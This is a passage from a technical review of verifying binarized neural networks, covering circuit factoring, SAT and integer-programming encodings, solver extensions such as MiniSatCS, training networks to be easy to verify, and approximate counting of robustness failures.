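This number somewhat overestimates the gates saved, because the circuit needs extra adders to combine the partial counts. But the definition also misses some opportunities, because factoring only uses equal weights. For example, neurons 1 and 3 have opposite weights on every input, so their matches always add up to 6, and a circuit could get one total by subtracting the other from 6.

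ABC's structural hashing would probably not find most of this sharing by itself. Suppose each neuron adds up its matches one at a time, from input 0 to input 5. Neurons 1 and 2 have the same weight for input 0, so they can share the start of the count. Their weights differ for input 1, so their running totals are different signals after that, even though their weights are the same again for input 2. Factoring reorders the additions so that the common part is summed separately. Rewriting looks at about four signals at a time, so it is unlikely to reorder a sum over hundreds of inputs this way.

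### Choosing what to share

No two factorings may use the same weight, because a neuron would then count that match twice. The optimization problem is to choose k non-overlapping factorings with the largest total saving. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard even for k = 1, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best single factoring.

The proof starts from a known hard problem about graphs. The graph has two groups of points, and lines connect some points in one group to some points in the other. The task is to choose a set A from one group and a set B from the other so that every point in A is connected to every point in B, and the number of these connections, |A| · |B|, is as large as possible.

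To turn this into a factoring problem, make each point of one group a neuron, each point of the other an input, and each line a connection with weight 1. Then add one more neuron that has a connection to every input. The neurons in A and the extra neuron can share their counts over B, which saves

(|A| + 1 − 1) · |B| = |A| · |B|.

The best factoring therefore gives the best choice of A and B, so a fast method for factoring would also solve the graph problem. In the paper's example, all four possible lines connect two points on one side to two on the other. The corresponding factoring has three neurons and two inputs, with a saving of (3 − 1) · 2 = 4.

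This construction leaves out a connection wherever the graph has no line. In a fully connected layer, neurons could also share weights of 0, which correspond to nothing in the graph, so the proof as written does not cover such layers. Cheng and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can in general get arbitrarily close to the best saving, unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-complete problems in subexponential time.

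In practice they use a greedy method. It takes the neurons one by one and, for each neuron i, tries every weight that no earlier factoring has used. The input with this weight is the starting input. For each starting input, the method builds a candidate factoring:

1. For every input, it lists the neurons whose unused weight there equals that of neuron i.
2. It removes from each list any neuron that is not also on the list for the starting input.
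3. For each shortened list, it collects all inputs on which those neurons can share a count.
4. It picks the combination of neurons and inputs with the largest saving.

The method keeps the best candidate for neuron i, marks the weights as used and moves to the next neuron. For the weights in the table, at neuron 1 it finds the count shared with neuron 2, which saves 2 comparisons. At neuron 2 it finds the count shared with neuron 3, which saves 4. This is the best possible here, because exactly two of the three neurons agree on each input, so each input can save at most one comparison. In other layers, an early choice may use up weights that a better factoring needs. This affects only the circuit's size, because any valid factoring preserves the network's outputs.

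For very large layers, Cheng and colleagues divide the neurons and weights into regions and process them in parallel, so nothing is shared between regions. They also tried replacing the counters with sorting networks, circuits that move all the ones to the front so that a single position shows whether the count reaches the threshold, but their first tests showed no benefit. Narodytska and colleagues, working at the same time, looked for savings within each neuron instead, and the two approaches could be combined.

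### Thirteen queries

The experiments used two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. The MNIST network had 784 one-bit inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The two traffic-sign networks had 2,352 inputs, with three bits for each pixel. Both had three hidden layers, with 500 neurons per layer in one network and 1,000 in the other. CryptoMiniSat ran with 16 threads on a cloud machine with 18 cores and 250 gigabytes of memory, with a limit of 90 minutes per query.

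Every query checked whether some input makes the scores of two given classes both reach a threshold T. Cheng and colleagues describe this as classifying an image "as a priority road sign and as a stop sign with high confidence". A class's score is the number of last-layer inputs that match its weights, so the maximum is 100, 500 or 1,000. The table also gives the threshold in ±1 form, calculated as 2 × matches − number of inputs.

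| Hidden layers | Threshold for both classes | As a ±1 sum | Verdict | Time without factoring | Time with factoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 18 of 100 | −64 | SAT | 2 min 16 s | 54 s |
| | 30 of 100 | −40 | SAT | 2 min 20 s | 57 s |
| | 60 of 100 | +20 | SAT | over 90 min | 10 min 50 s |
| | 90 of 100 | +80 | UNSAT | 2 min 5 s | 1 min 0 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 90 of 500 | −320 | SAT | 10 min 28 s | 4 min 9 s |
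| | 150 of 500 | −200 | SAT | 10 min 47 s | 4 min 52 s |
| | 200 of 500 | −100 | SAT | 10 min 48 s | 4 min 19 s |
| | 300 of 500 | +100 | none | over 90 min | over 90 min |
| | 475 of 500 | +450 | UNSAT | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 1,000 | 120 of 1,000 | −760 | SAT | out of memory | 9 min 41 s |
| | 180 of 1,000 | −640 | SAT | out of memory | 9 min 44 s |
| | 300 of 1,000 | −400 | SAT | out of memory | 9 min 28 s |
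| | 400 of 1,000 | −200 | SAT | out of memory | 9 min 35 s |

The solver settled seven queries both with and without factoring. Factoring made six of them between 2.1 and 2.5 times faster. The seventh, the proof for the network with 500 neurons per layer, took 31 percent longer. Cheng and colleagues do not discuss the slowdown. A smaller formula does not always shorten the search, and since they give only one time per query, part of the difference may be chance. The only other proof among the seven, for MNIST, became about twice as fast, so the evidence that factoring speeds up proofs is mixed.

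Five more queries were answered only with factoring, including all four on the largest network. Memory was the obstacle there. At about seven AND nodes per counted bit, the three networks would need roughly 0.7 million, 12 million and 30 million nodes without sharing.

The times for the low thresholds barely depend on the threshold. On the largest network, all four are within 16 seconds of each other. The solver probably spent most of the time reading and preparing the formula and little of it searching, in which case factoring helped mainly by making the formula shorter. The paper does not give the number of clauses before and after factoring, so this cannot be confirmed directly. The times cover only the SAT solver, not the search for factorings or the translation through Yosys and ABC.

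No version solved the query at 300 of 500. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this threshold is close to the point where the answer changes from SAT to UNSAT. Their MNIST results fit this explanation, since the query at 60 took over ten times as long as those at 30 and 90. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also reports longer solving times near such a boundary, with a different solver and networks built directly from logic gates.

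### Why some queries may stay out of reach

A better solver might settle the query at 300 of 500, but verifying a BNN is NP-complete, so other queries may be too hard for every known method. Cheng and colleagues prove the NP-completeness in two steps.

One step is short: running the network on a given input and evaluating the property takes time proportional to the size of both.

The other step extends the earlier conversion of a single clause to any 3SAT problem, a CNF formula with three literals in each clause. The result is a BNN with a single layer. Each clause becomes a neuron, and each variable becomes an input, +1 for true and −1 for false. A plain literal gets weight −1 and a negated literal gets weight +1, so a true literal always adds −1 to the neuron's sum and a false one adds +1. If the formula has m variables, the network also has an extra input x₍ₘ₊₁₎, with weight −1 in every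 neuron, and each neuron has a bias of −1. When t of the three literals are true, the sum is

(3 − 2t) − x₍ₘ₊₁₎ − 1.

| True literals, t | Sum when x₍ₘ₊₁₎ = +1 | Sum when x₍ₘ₊₁₎ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +3 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | −5 | −3 |

With x₍ₘ₊₁₎ = +1, the neuron outputs −1 exactly when its clause is true. The formula therefore has a solution if and only if some input triggers the risk

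φ_risk = (x₍ₘ₊₁₎ = +1) AND (every neuron outputs −1).

The preprint mistakenly uses the implication "if x₍ₘ₊₁₎ = +1, then every neuron outputs −1" instead of the AND. Any input with x₍ₘ₊₁₎ = −1 makes this implication true whatever the neurons output, so every network would show the risk, even one built from a formula without a solution. The AND repairs the proof, and the theorem stands. Requiring every neuron to output −1 would be enough by itself. If every neuron outputs −1 and x₍ₘ₊₁₎ = −1, the right-hand column shows that every clause has at least two true literals, so the input still solves the formula.

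Binarization therefore does not make verification easy in the worst case. Cheng and colleagues remark that the problem is no simpler than for floating-point networks with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative sums with zero. A BNN's advantage is that it translates efficiently into SAT. Using more bits can make verification harder. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) shows that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification is a formula over bit vectors. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as any in NP, and most researchers believe they are harder.

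### What the thirteen properties mean

The middle column of the results table suggests that most of the SAT verdicts are weak findings, although this is an inference from the paper's conversion rule and Cheng and colleagues do not discuss it. A score of 50 matches out of 100 corresponds to a sum of 0, which is evidence neither for nor against the class. A score of 18 corresponds to −64, which is strong evidence against the class. A network that gives both "stop" and "priority road" at least 18 matches may still have classified the image as a third sign, because the property does not mention the other classes. Many ordinary images probably meet this condition, and testing a few of them might have found a counterexample without a solver.

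Nine of the ten SAT verdicts have thresholds below half, and the other, the MNIST query at 60, has one above half, with both sums reaching +20. The ten verdicts also overlap, so together they establish only one fact about each network. For example, an input on which both scores reach 400 also meets the thresholds 300, 180 and 120, so one counterexample would have been enough for all four queries on the largest network.

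The two proofs may be weaker than they look, too. Suppose the two classes have equal weights on a of the n inputs to the last layer. An input with equal weights can match both classes at once, but one with different weights matches exactly one of them. The two scores together can then be at most 2a + (n − a) = n + a. If both are to reach T, this total must be at least 2T, so

a ≥ 2T − n.

For both classes to reach 90 of 100, their weights would have to match on at least 80 inputs. For both to reach 475 of 500, they would have to match on at least 450. Unrelated weights match on about half the inputs, and the network is trained to tell different signs apart. The paper doesn't print the weights, so the level of agreement is unknown. Unless it was unusually high, the last layer alone rules out these risks, and we learn nothing about the hidden layers from the proofs. CryptoMiniSat may have needed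 half an hour for the traffic-sign proof because it had to derive a simple fact about totals from millions of clauses about single gates.

The shortcut does not settle the unsolved query, for which 100 equal weights out of 500 would be enough. The MNIST query at 60 is therefore the most informative solved query. It is also a good result for factoring, because the solver did not finish it in 90 minutes without factoring.

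Even there, the counterexample need not look like a digit. The property module could restrict the inputs, but the listed properties restrict only the outputs, so the solver can return any of the 2^784 bit patterns, nearly all of which look like random noise. For traffic signs there are 2^2352 patterns, and a camera pointed at a road would produce very few of them. A SAT verdict is therefore less worrying in practice, but an UNSAT verdict is stronger because it covers every possible input. Checking whether the network confuses real signs would require limiting the search to inputs near real photographs, as local robustness does.

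Cheng and colleagues do not report how accurately their networks classify images, so it is also unclear whether the networks were good enough to use. They do not mention proof certificates either, so accepting the two UNSAT verdicts means trusting the solver and the programs that produced the formula.

### ABC's provers on neural networks since 2017

As of October 2026, no later publication appears to have run ABC's simplifiers or provers on a miter made from a neural network and a property. The closest work, *Logic Synthesis of Binarized Neural Networks for Efficient Circuit Implementation* (Chi and Jiang, 2021), turns BNN layers into dedicated circuits and shares logic between neurons through a method called matrix covering. Its aim is to save chip area and wiring. Giacobbe and colleagues also make a comparison with ABC, but their neural network is part of the proof, not the system under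 test.

Later research on verifying BNNs took other approaches. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) cites the fortiss paper and also relies on a SAT solver. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* builds the neuron's threshold condition into the solver, which can then handle a neuron without first breaking its count into gates. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) describes the network with linear inequalities over whole numbers instead of Boolean formulas. The standard version of that approach is often hard to solve as well, and the paper proposes two techniques to improve it. For quantized networks, *QNNVerifier* (2021) applies software verification methods to the program code that implements the network.

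It is hard to predict how ABC's own engines would have done on the fortiss miters. Rewriting and sweeping might remove redundancy that factoring misses, such as neurons with opposite weights. The MNIST miter, at an estimated 0.7 million nodes, is well within the sizes that ABC's developers say it can handle. But a BNN circuit consists mostly of adders, and according to *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025), circuits made largely of arithmetic units are usually very hard to compare because they contain so many AND and exclusive-OR gates. The circuits in that paper include multipliers, which a BNN does not need, so the fortiss miters may be easier. A simple test would be to run ABC's `fraig -p` command on the MNIST miter and compare the time with CryptoMiniSat's.

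## Encoding neurons directly for a SAT solver

The fortiss group hoped to stop using Yosys and ABC and write the clauses itself. Narodytska and colleagues worked that way from the start.

### Counting in clauses

A neuron's threshold condition is a cardinality constraint, a requirement that at least k of n literals are true. As in the circuit, inputs with weight −1 enter negated. The output y is true exactly when the constraint holds:

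y ⇔ (l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ ≥ k)

The last layer takes the same form. If two classes give an input equal weight, the input adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect which score is higher. The remaining inputs give another cardinality constraint.

For "at least 2 of 3", six clauses are enough. Three have the form (NOT y OR l₁ OR l₂), because the neuron cannot fire if two inputs are false. The other three have the form (y OR NOT l₁ OR NOT l₂). Listing combinations like this soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows, since "at least 50 of 100" would take about 10^29 clauses of each kind.

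Narodytska and colleagues instead use a sequential counter, an encoding that Carsten Sinz published in 2005. It adds a variable r(i, j) that is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. Each new literal updates the count:

r(i, j) ⇔ r(i−1, j) OR (lᵢ AND r(i−1, j−1))

Here r(i−1, 0) is always true, since any set contains at least zero true literals. For "at least 2 of 3" and the input 101, the counter takes these values:

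| Literals counted | Newest literal | At least 1 true | At least 2 true |
|---|---|---|---|
| l₁ | 1 | r(1,1) = 1 | r(1,2) = 0 |
| l₁, l₂ | 0 | r(2,1) = 1 | r(2,2) = 0 |
| l₁, l₂, l₃ | 1 | r(3,1) = 1 | r(3,2) = 1 |

The neuron's output equals r(3,2), so it fires. This encoding has six extra variables and 19 clauses. It is larger than the direct version, but its size grows only in proportion to n × k. "At least 50 of 100" needs 5,000 variables and about 20,000 clauses.

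That is still a lot for one neuron, and the network of Narodytska and colleagues had 500 hidden neurons, in layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100. If every threshold were half the number of inputs, the last three layers alone would need 3 million variables and 12 million clauses. The largest formula in their experiments was about that size, and the average had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. The first layer, with 784 inputs, would add 61 million variables if every pixel could change. Its encoding was probably much smaller because the network first turns each pixel into a single bit. A slight change in brightness can flip only the bits of pixels near the cut-off, and the other bits become constants.

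*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* also reports millions of variables and clauses for networks of a few hundred neurons. It describes each neuron's encoding as growing with n rather than n × k, which is correct for encodings built from adders but not for sequential counters.

### Robustness on handwritten digits

Narodytska and colleagues tested local robustness on MNIST and two harder variants, one with rotated digits and one with a patch of another image behind the digit. The network's accuracy on the three datasets was 95.7, 71 and 70 percent. From each dataset they took 200 correctly classified images and checked whether changing every pixel by at most ε of the 256 grey levels could produce a wrong label, with ε set to 1, 3 or 5. They first searched for a counterexample by changing only the half of the pixels that mattered most to the network's answer. If they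 found none, they allowed all pixels to change. The time limit was 300 seconds per image.

They compared three methods. The first ran the SAT solver Glucose on the whole formula. The second described the network with inequalities over whole numbers and used the integer-programming solver SCIP. The third split the SAT formula after the first layer. One part generates a set of first-layer outputs that an allowed perturbation can produce, and the other checks whether the set leads to a wrong label. If it does not, the solver finds which of those outputs are enough to rule out a wrong label, and the search skips every later set that contains them.

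| Dataset | ε | Solved by SAT, whole formula | Solved by SAT, split search | Solved by integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 180 | 171 | 130 |
| MNIST | 5 | 191 | 188 | 165 |
| Rotated digits | 1 | 179 | 197 | 125 |
| Rotated digits | 5 | 196 | 198 | 170 |
| Image backgrounds | 1 | 191 | 191 | 143 |
| Image backgrounds | 5 | 104 | 116 | 70 |

Both SAT methods solved more images than integer programming in every row. On MNIST with ε = 1, integer programming averaged 31.5 seconds and SAT on the whole formula averaged 77.3, but these averages cover only solved images. The integer programming average excludes 50 images that SAT solved, which were probably among the harder ones.

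"Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples, which the paper counts separately for the images with backgrounds. With ε = 1, 138 of the 191 solved images were robust. With ε = 5, the network was fragile. The split search proved only four images robust and found counterexamples for 112. The method therefore worked on a network of this size.

### Keeping the count whole

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT avoided the large formula by changing the solver. Their MiniSatCS, which they present in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, extends the SAT solver MiniSat so that it can store a whole neuron as one constraint. For each constraint it keeps a running count of the literals that are already true or false. Two rules then replace the thousands of clauses. For y ⇔ (at least k of n literals are true), they are:

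- **Target inference:** if k literals are true, y is true. If n − k + 1 literals are false, y is false.
- **Operand inference:** if y is true and n − k literals are false, all the others are true. If y is false and k − 1 literals are true, all the others are false.

For an "at least 2 of 3" neuron, two equal inputs determine the output. If the output is known, one input with the opposite value determines the other two. For example, if the neuron fires and x₁ is 0, then x₂ and x₃ must be 1.

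The earlier proof that the toy neuron tolerates one flipped bit at 111 used 17 clauses over seven variables. MiniSatCS would need only two constraints and one clause over four variables:

- the neuron, y ⇔ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2)
- the distance limit, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, since at most one input may lose its 1
- the failure to search for, (NOT y)

Suppose the solver tries x₁ = 1. Since y is false and one literal is true, operand inference sets x₂ and x₃ to 0, which violates the distance limit. So x₁ must be 0. The distance limit then forces x₂ and x₃ to 1, and target inference makes y true, which contradicts (NOT y). The result is UNSAT, as before. After a conflict, MiniSatCS learns an ordinary clause, so the rest of the solver can work as usual.

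Jia and Rinard compared solvers on 40 MNIST images and a network with about 48,000 neurons (counted from its layer sizes). MiniSatCS took 0.66 seconds per image on average. Unmodified MiniSat with sequential counters took 226 seconds, the general-purpose solver Z3 took 147, and RoundingSat, which reasons directly with weighted sums of Boolean variables, took 34. Across all their comparisons, MiniSatCS was 1.35 to about 5,100 times faster by average solving time. CryptoMiniSat-BNN, a newer solver that also produces proofs, uses essentially the same rules.

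### Training a network to be checked

That network was easy to verify because Jia and Rinard had trained it to be. On a network of the same design without all of their training changes, MiniSatCS failed to finish 65 percent of the 40 images within an hour each.

Setting many of a network's weights to 0 makes it easier for a SAT solver, because it removes inputs from the count. Narodytska and three co-authors did this in a 2020 paper, *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*. The paper's training method, as Jia and Rinard describe it, sets a weight to 0 when its underlying real value is close to zero. A fully connected network with about 20,000 remaining weights reached 95.2 percent accuracy on MNIST.

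The method works less well for convolutional networks. It removes most weights from the large fully connected layers and few from the convolutional ones, where each remaining weight appears in many neurons because the same small set of weights is applied at every position in the image. Jia and Rinard's alternative, BinMask, gives every weight a second trainable number and drops the weight when that number turns negative. On a small MNIST network, both methods removed just over 80 percent of all weights, but BinMask removed 91 percent of those in the first layer, compared with 16 percent for the earlier method. Average solving time fell from 756 to 0.002 seconds, while accuracy fell slightly, from 97.59 to 97.35 percent.

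Larger networks also needed lower thresholds. Jia and Rinard write each neuron as "at most b of n literals are true" and penalize every b above 5 during training. A small b lets the solver infer the output after seeing only a few true literals. It also makes the neuron more predictable. If the literals were independent coin flips, a neuron that fires when at most 10 of 20 are true would fire 59 percent of the time, compared with 0.13 percent for a limit of 3.

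On the large MNIST network, the penalty reduced the average b from 148 to 2.7 and the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005, making verification almost half a million times faster. Unmodified MiniSat needed only 0.242 seconds on the easier network that resulted, so the special solver was about 50 times faster there, and the solver matters more on harder networks.

A network that is easy to verify may still be fragile, so Jia and Rinard also trained for robustness by including attacked images in the training data. Such attacks follow the network's gradient, the direction in which its scores change fastest. The sign function's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so training uses a smooth substitute, but the usual one produces weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network trained this way classified 22.79 percent of the test images correctly under attack,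 but the exact check confirmed only 11.13 percent as robust. A better substitute, together with counterexamples from MiniSatCS, raised the confirmed share to 22.55 percent.

The gap between accuracy under attack and proven robustness can be even larger. One MNIST network was trained against changes of up to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, then tested against changes of up to 0.3. It classified 70.68 percent of the images correctly under attack, but it was provably robust on only 25.45 percent, with almost no timeouts. The attack alone therefore overestimated the network's robustness nearly threefold.

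The table compares the small BNNs with real-valued networks of the same layout. Jia and Rinard took the results for the real-valued networks from a 2019 paper by Xiao and colleagues. "Proved" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The times include building the formula.

| Task and limit on each pixel's change | BNN: accuracy | BNN: proved | BNN: time | Real-valued: accuracy | Real-valued: proved | Real-valued: time |
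|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.44% | 89.29% | 0.016 s | 98.68% | 94.33% | 5.5 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.31% | 66.42% | 0.015 s | 97.33% | 80.68% | 7.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.58% | 26.13% | 0.027 s | 61.12% | 45.93% | 66 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 37.75% | 18.93% | 0.033 s | 40.45% | 20.27% | 61 s |

The BNNs are hundreds to thousands of times faster to verify, but they are less accurate and less often provably robust in every row. With the larger layout, however, they are more often provably robust for the wider limit on both datasets, with 77.59 against 59.6 percent on MNIST and 22.55 against 19.8 percent on CIFAR-10. Part of that lead comes from the other verifier timing out on 24.1 percent of its MNIST images and 5.4 percent of its CIFAR-10 images.

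The speed also makes it practical to verify more complicated properties. Jia and Rinard combined two MNIST networks and rejected any image on which they disagreed. An attacker then has to make both networks give the same wrong answer, which was possible for 17.21 percent of the images, compared with 22.41 percent when attacking the better network alone.

### The price of an easy network

On the large CIFAR-10 network, the strongest penalty on thresholds reduced accuracy from 53.91 to 35.17 percent but made the network more robust. MiniSatCS proved about 20 percent of the full test set robust with the penalty, whereas without it the solver proved none of 40 sample images robust and left only 5 percent undecided.

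The penalty's effect on MNIST is less clear. Accuracy fell from 98.88 to 96.26 percent, which more than tripled the errors. Without the penalty, MiniSatCS proved 5 percent of the 40 images robust and left 65 percent undecided, so the true share of robust images was between 5 and 70 percent. With the penalty, the share was 52 percent. The penalty may have made the network more robust, or only made its robustness easier to prove.

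Some of the robustness also comes from rounding the inputs coarsely. Jia and Rinard round brightness to multiples of 0.61 for MNIST, which leaves three levels. A black pixel stays at the lowest level even if its brightness rises by 0.3, and most pixels in an MNIST image are black. The proofs are still valid because the rounding is part of the network. Such coarse rounding works well for black-and-white digits but would remove important detail from many other images. For CIFAR-10 they use a much finer step, 0.064, and the provable robustness is far lower.

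A network that is easy to verify is a reasonable choice when the designer can give up some accuracy for a guarantee. It doesn't help someone who has to verify a network already in use, because retraining produces a different network, and a proof about that network doesn't apply to the original.

### Integer programming catches up

Kim and Luedtke trained nine ordinary, dense BNNs on MNIST, with two to four hidden layers and 200 to 1,100 hidden neurons, and used ten images for each. Their main experiments limit the total change over all pixels, where a change of 1 equals one pixel going from black to white.

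Integer programming describes "y ⇔ at least 2 of 3" with two inequalities:

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2y

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 + 2y

If all variables are 0 or 1, these constraints describe the neuron exactly. But the solver first allows fractions, which makes the problem much easier, and uses the result to bound how far a wrong class could score above the correct one. If the bound shows that no wrong class can score higher, the image is robust. Otherwise the solver has to split the problem into cases. With fractions, the input 110 allows y = ½, although the real neuron fires. Such errors add up over many neurons, and the bound becomes too loose to prove anything without many case splits.

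Kim and Luedtke made two improvements. First, they solve a single problem that includes the choice of wrong answer, whereas earlier methods solved nine separate problems for ten digits, one for each wrong answer. Second, they derive facts about one layer at a time before starting the main search. A total input change of ε can move a first-layer sum by at most ε, so a neuron whose sum is further than ε from its threshold keeps its output. Fixed neurons in one layer help to fix neurons in the next. They also look for pairs of neurons that restrict each other, such as two that can never fire together.

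The table shows the largest total change against which each method could prove robustness, averaged over ten images. Each attempt had an hour.

| Hidden layers | Error rate | Nine separate problems | One problem | One problem with derived facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 7.53% | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5.08% | 5.55 | 6.35 | 7.35 |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 2.32% | 0.64 | 2.17 | 3.88 |

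The improvements matter most for the largest network, which is also the most accurate. Across 445 test cases, the derived facts reduced the typical time from 212 to 26 seconds and the number of cases the solver had to examine from about 9,200 to 7. Even so, a change of 3.88 is smaller than the change from turning four black pixels white.

Kim and Luedtke's main comparison covers only integer-programming methods, so it does not show whether these methods have overtaken SAT. They also tested one network, with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons, by limiting how much each pixel could change. The largest change they could prove safe averaged 0.032, or about 8 grey levels. MiniSatCS handled changes of 0.3 in milliseconds, but its networks were sparse and their inputs had three brightness levels, while Kim and Luedtke's network was dense and its inputs had 256.

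For networks trained to be easy to verify, MiniSatCS has stronger published results than integer programming. For dense networks, it is unclear which approach is better, and running MiniSatCS on Kim and Luedtke's nine networks would be a fair test. Integer programming is convenient when the definition of distance changes, since the same formulation can handle a limit on each pixel, on the total change or on the Euclidean distance. The two approaches could also be combined, because each fact that Kim and Luedtke derive is equivalent to a clause with one or two literals, which any SAT solver can use. For instance, "neurons i and k never fire together" is (NOT xᵢ OR NOT xₖ).

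### What a circuit shares and what it hides

A circuit of adders is much smaller than a set of sequential counters. At seven AND nodes per counted bit, a neuron with 100 inputs takes about 700 nodes, or 2,100 clauses, compared with 20,000 clauses for a sequential counter. The direct encoding gives every neuron its own counter, while a circuit tool can simplify across neurons. Factoring lets several neurons use the same partial count, and ABC can merge equal signals and remove constants. Narodytska and colleagues called sharing variables between counters a promising next step.

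The disadvantage of adders is that they hide simple consequences from the solver. Take a neuron that fires when at least 3 of 4 inputs are true, and suppose that it fires and x₁ is 0. The other three inputs must then be 1. MiniSatCS infers this at once, and so does a solver working on a sequential counter. An adder circuit, however, writes the total as three bits worth 4, 2 and 1, and the neuron fires when

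t₄ OR (t₂ AND t₁)

is true. With x₁ = 0 the total cannot be 4, so t₄ must be 0, but no single gate contains that information. The solver has to guess a value and run into a contradiction before it can continue. One guess is enough here, but a neuron with hundreds of inputs may need many, and the solver has to repeat such work throughout the network.

ABC cannot avoid this by keeping the count whole, because an and-inverter graph has no node for a count. Once the neuron has been converted to gates, a solver like MiniSatCS can no longer apply its two rules to it. MiniSatCS cannot easily share partial counts, because a partial count is a number and its constraints contain only Boolean variables. A tool could get some of both benefits by simplifying the network before writing any gates, for example by finding constant neurons as Kim and Luedtke do, and then passing the remaining neurons to the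 solver, each as a single constraint.

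## Counting failures and checking the proofs

A SAT verdict on local robustness means that the network misclassifies at least one nearby input, which is rarely surprising. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, argue that some failures are normal because training is a statistical process. Designers usually claim only that a network behaves well with high probability. In their benchmark, 835 of the 960 robustness queries have a counterexample. Each image has 100 black-or-white pixels, so flipping at most two of them gives 5,051 possible images, including the original. The verdict is SAT whether the network misclassifies one of these images or 2,000.

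Quantitative verification counts the inputs that violate the property. Dividing this count by the number of allowed inputs gives the probability that a random input violates the property, if all allowed inputs are equally likely.

### Counting through a formula

A SAT solver works on a formula with many more variables than the network has inputs, so the number of satisfying assignments can differ from the number of inputs they represent. Baluta and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires when x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2. Their encoding sorts the inputs, so it adds a variable y₁ for "at least one is true" and y₂ for "both are true". To use fewer clauses, it leaves y₁ free when y₂ is 1. The formula then has two satisfying assignments, one for each value of y₁, although the neuron fires for only one input, x₁ = x₃ = 1.

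The remedy is to count different values of the input variables and ignore the rest. This gives the right number if the encoding meets two conditions, which the paper calls equi-witnessability:

- Every solution of the original problem extends to at least one solution of the formula.
- Every solution of the formula, cut down to the original variables, solves the original problem.

Tseitin's translation of circuits into clauses meets both conditions. Baluta and colleagues prove that their encoding does too, and that such encodings can be joined with AND without changing the count. Their tool, NPAQ, can therefore encode each neuron separately and add the property at the end.

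Even with a suitable formula, exact counting is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any CNF formula, which most researchers believe is much harder than finding one solution. NPAQ therefore estimates the count with a program called ApproxMC.

### Halving the solutions

ApproxMC adds random XOR constraints to the formula. Each one picks a random set of input variables and requires the number of ones among them to be odd, or to be even. About half of all solutions meet such a condition. After m constraints, roughly one solution in 2^m is left. Once few enough remain, a SAT solver lists all n of them, and the estimate is

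count ≈ n · 2^m.

If 40 solutions remain after 20 constraints, for example, the estimate is about 42 million.

The toy neuron with three inputs fires on four of them: 110, 101, 011 and 111. One XOR constraint gives these estimates:

| Constraint | Firing inputs that remain | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ⊕ x₂ = 1 | 101, 011 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| x₁ ⊕ x₃ = 1 | 110, 011 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ = 1 | 111 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
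| x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ = 0 | 110, 101, 011 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

A single estimate can be well off, so the counter repeats the procedure with new constraints and takes the median. For a true count S and an estimate c, the guarantee is

Pr[ S/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)·S ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The user chooses the tolerance ε and the error probability δ. Most of the experiments use ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true value in at least 80 percent of runs. For example, if an estimate of 10 percent is within that factor, the true share is between 5.6 and 18 percent.

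Tighter settings take longer. On one fairness query, lowering ε from 0.8 to 0.1 raised the running time from 16 minutes to more than three hours. The estimate changed by only about 9 percent, so the counter may often be more accurate than its guarantee.

### Robustness, trojans and fairness

Baluta and colleagues trained 84 BNNs with up to about 51,000 parameters. NPAQ answered 97.1 percent of 1,056 counting queries within 24 hours each. For robustness they took 30 images of handwritten digits per network and counted the misclassified neighbours. The average shares were:

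| Hidden layers | Test accuracy | Misclassified, up to 2 flips | Misclassified, exactly 5 flips | Timeouts at 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.10% | 22.27% | 0 of 30 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.63% | 27.91% | 0 of 30 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.25% | 24.04% | 4 of 30 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.15% | 38.70% | 17 of 30 |

These numbers are much more informative than four SAT verdicts but do not reliably rank the networks. Each estimate may be off by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, so two estimates must differ by a factor of 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 before the guarantee is enough to show which true count is larger. Estimates in the same column differ by a factor of at most 1.74. The 38.70 percent figure also covers only the 13 images on which NPAQ finished.

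The same problem affects a finding about training on attacked images. In 11 of 16 cases, the retrained network had more misclassified neighbours than the original, which Baluta and colleagues take as support for an earlier suggestion that plain BNNs are more robust. The largest increase was from 518 to 961, a factor of 1.86. Averaging over 30 images may cancel some of the error, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that it will.

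Even at five flips, an image has only about 75 million neighbours, so a program could count the failures exactly by running a network of this size on all of them, probably within minutes. The trojan and fairness regions are too large for this, with 2^96 and 2^66 inputs respectively.

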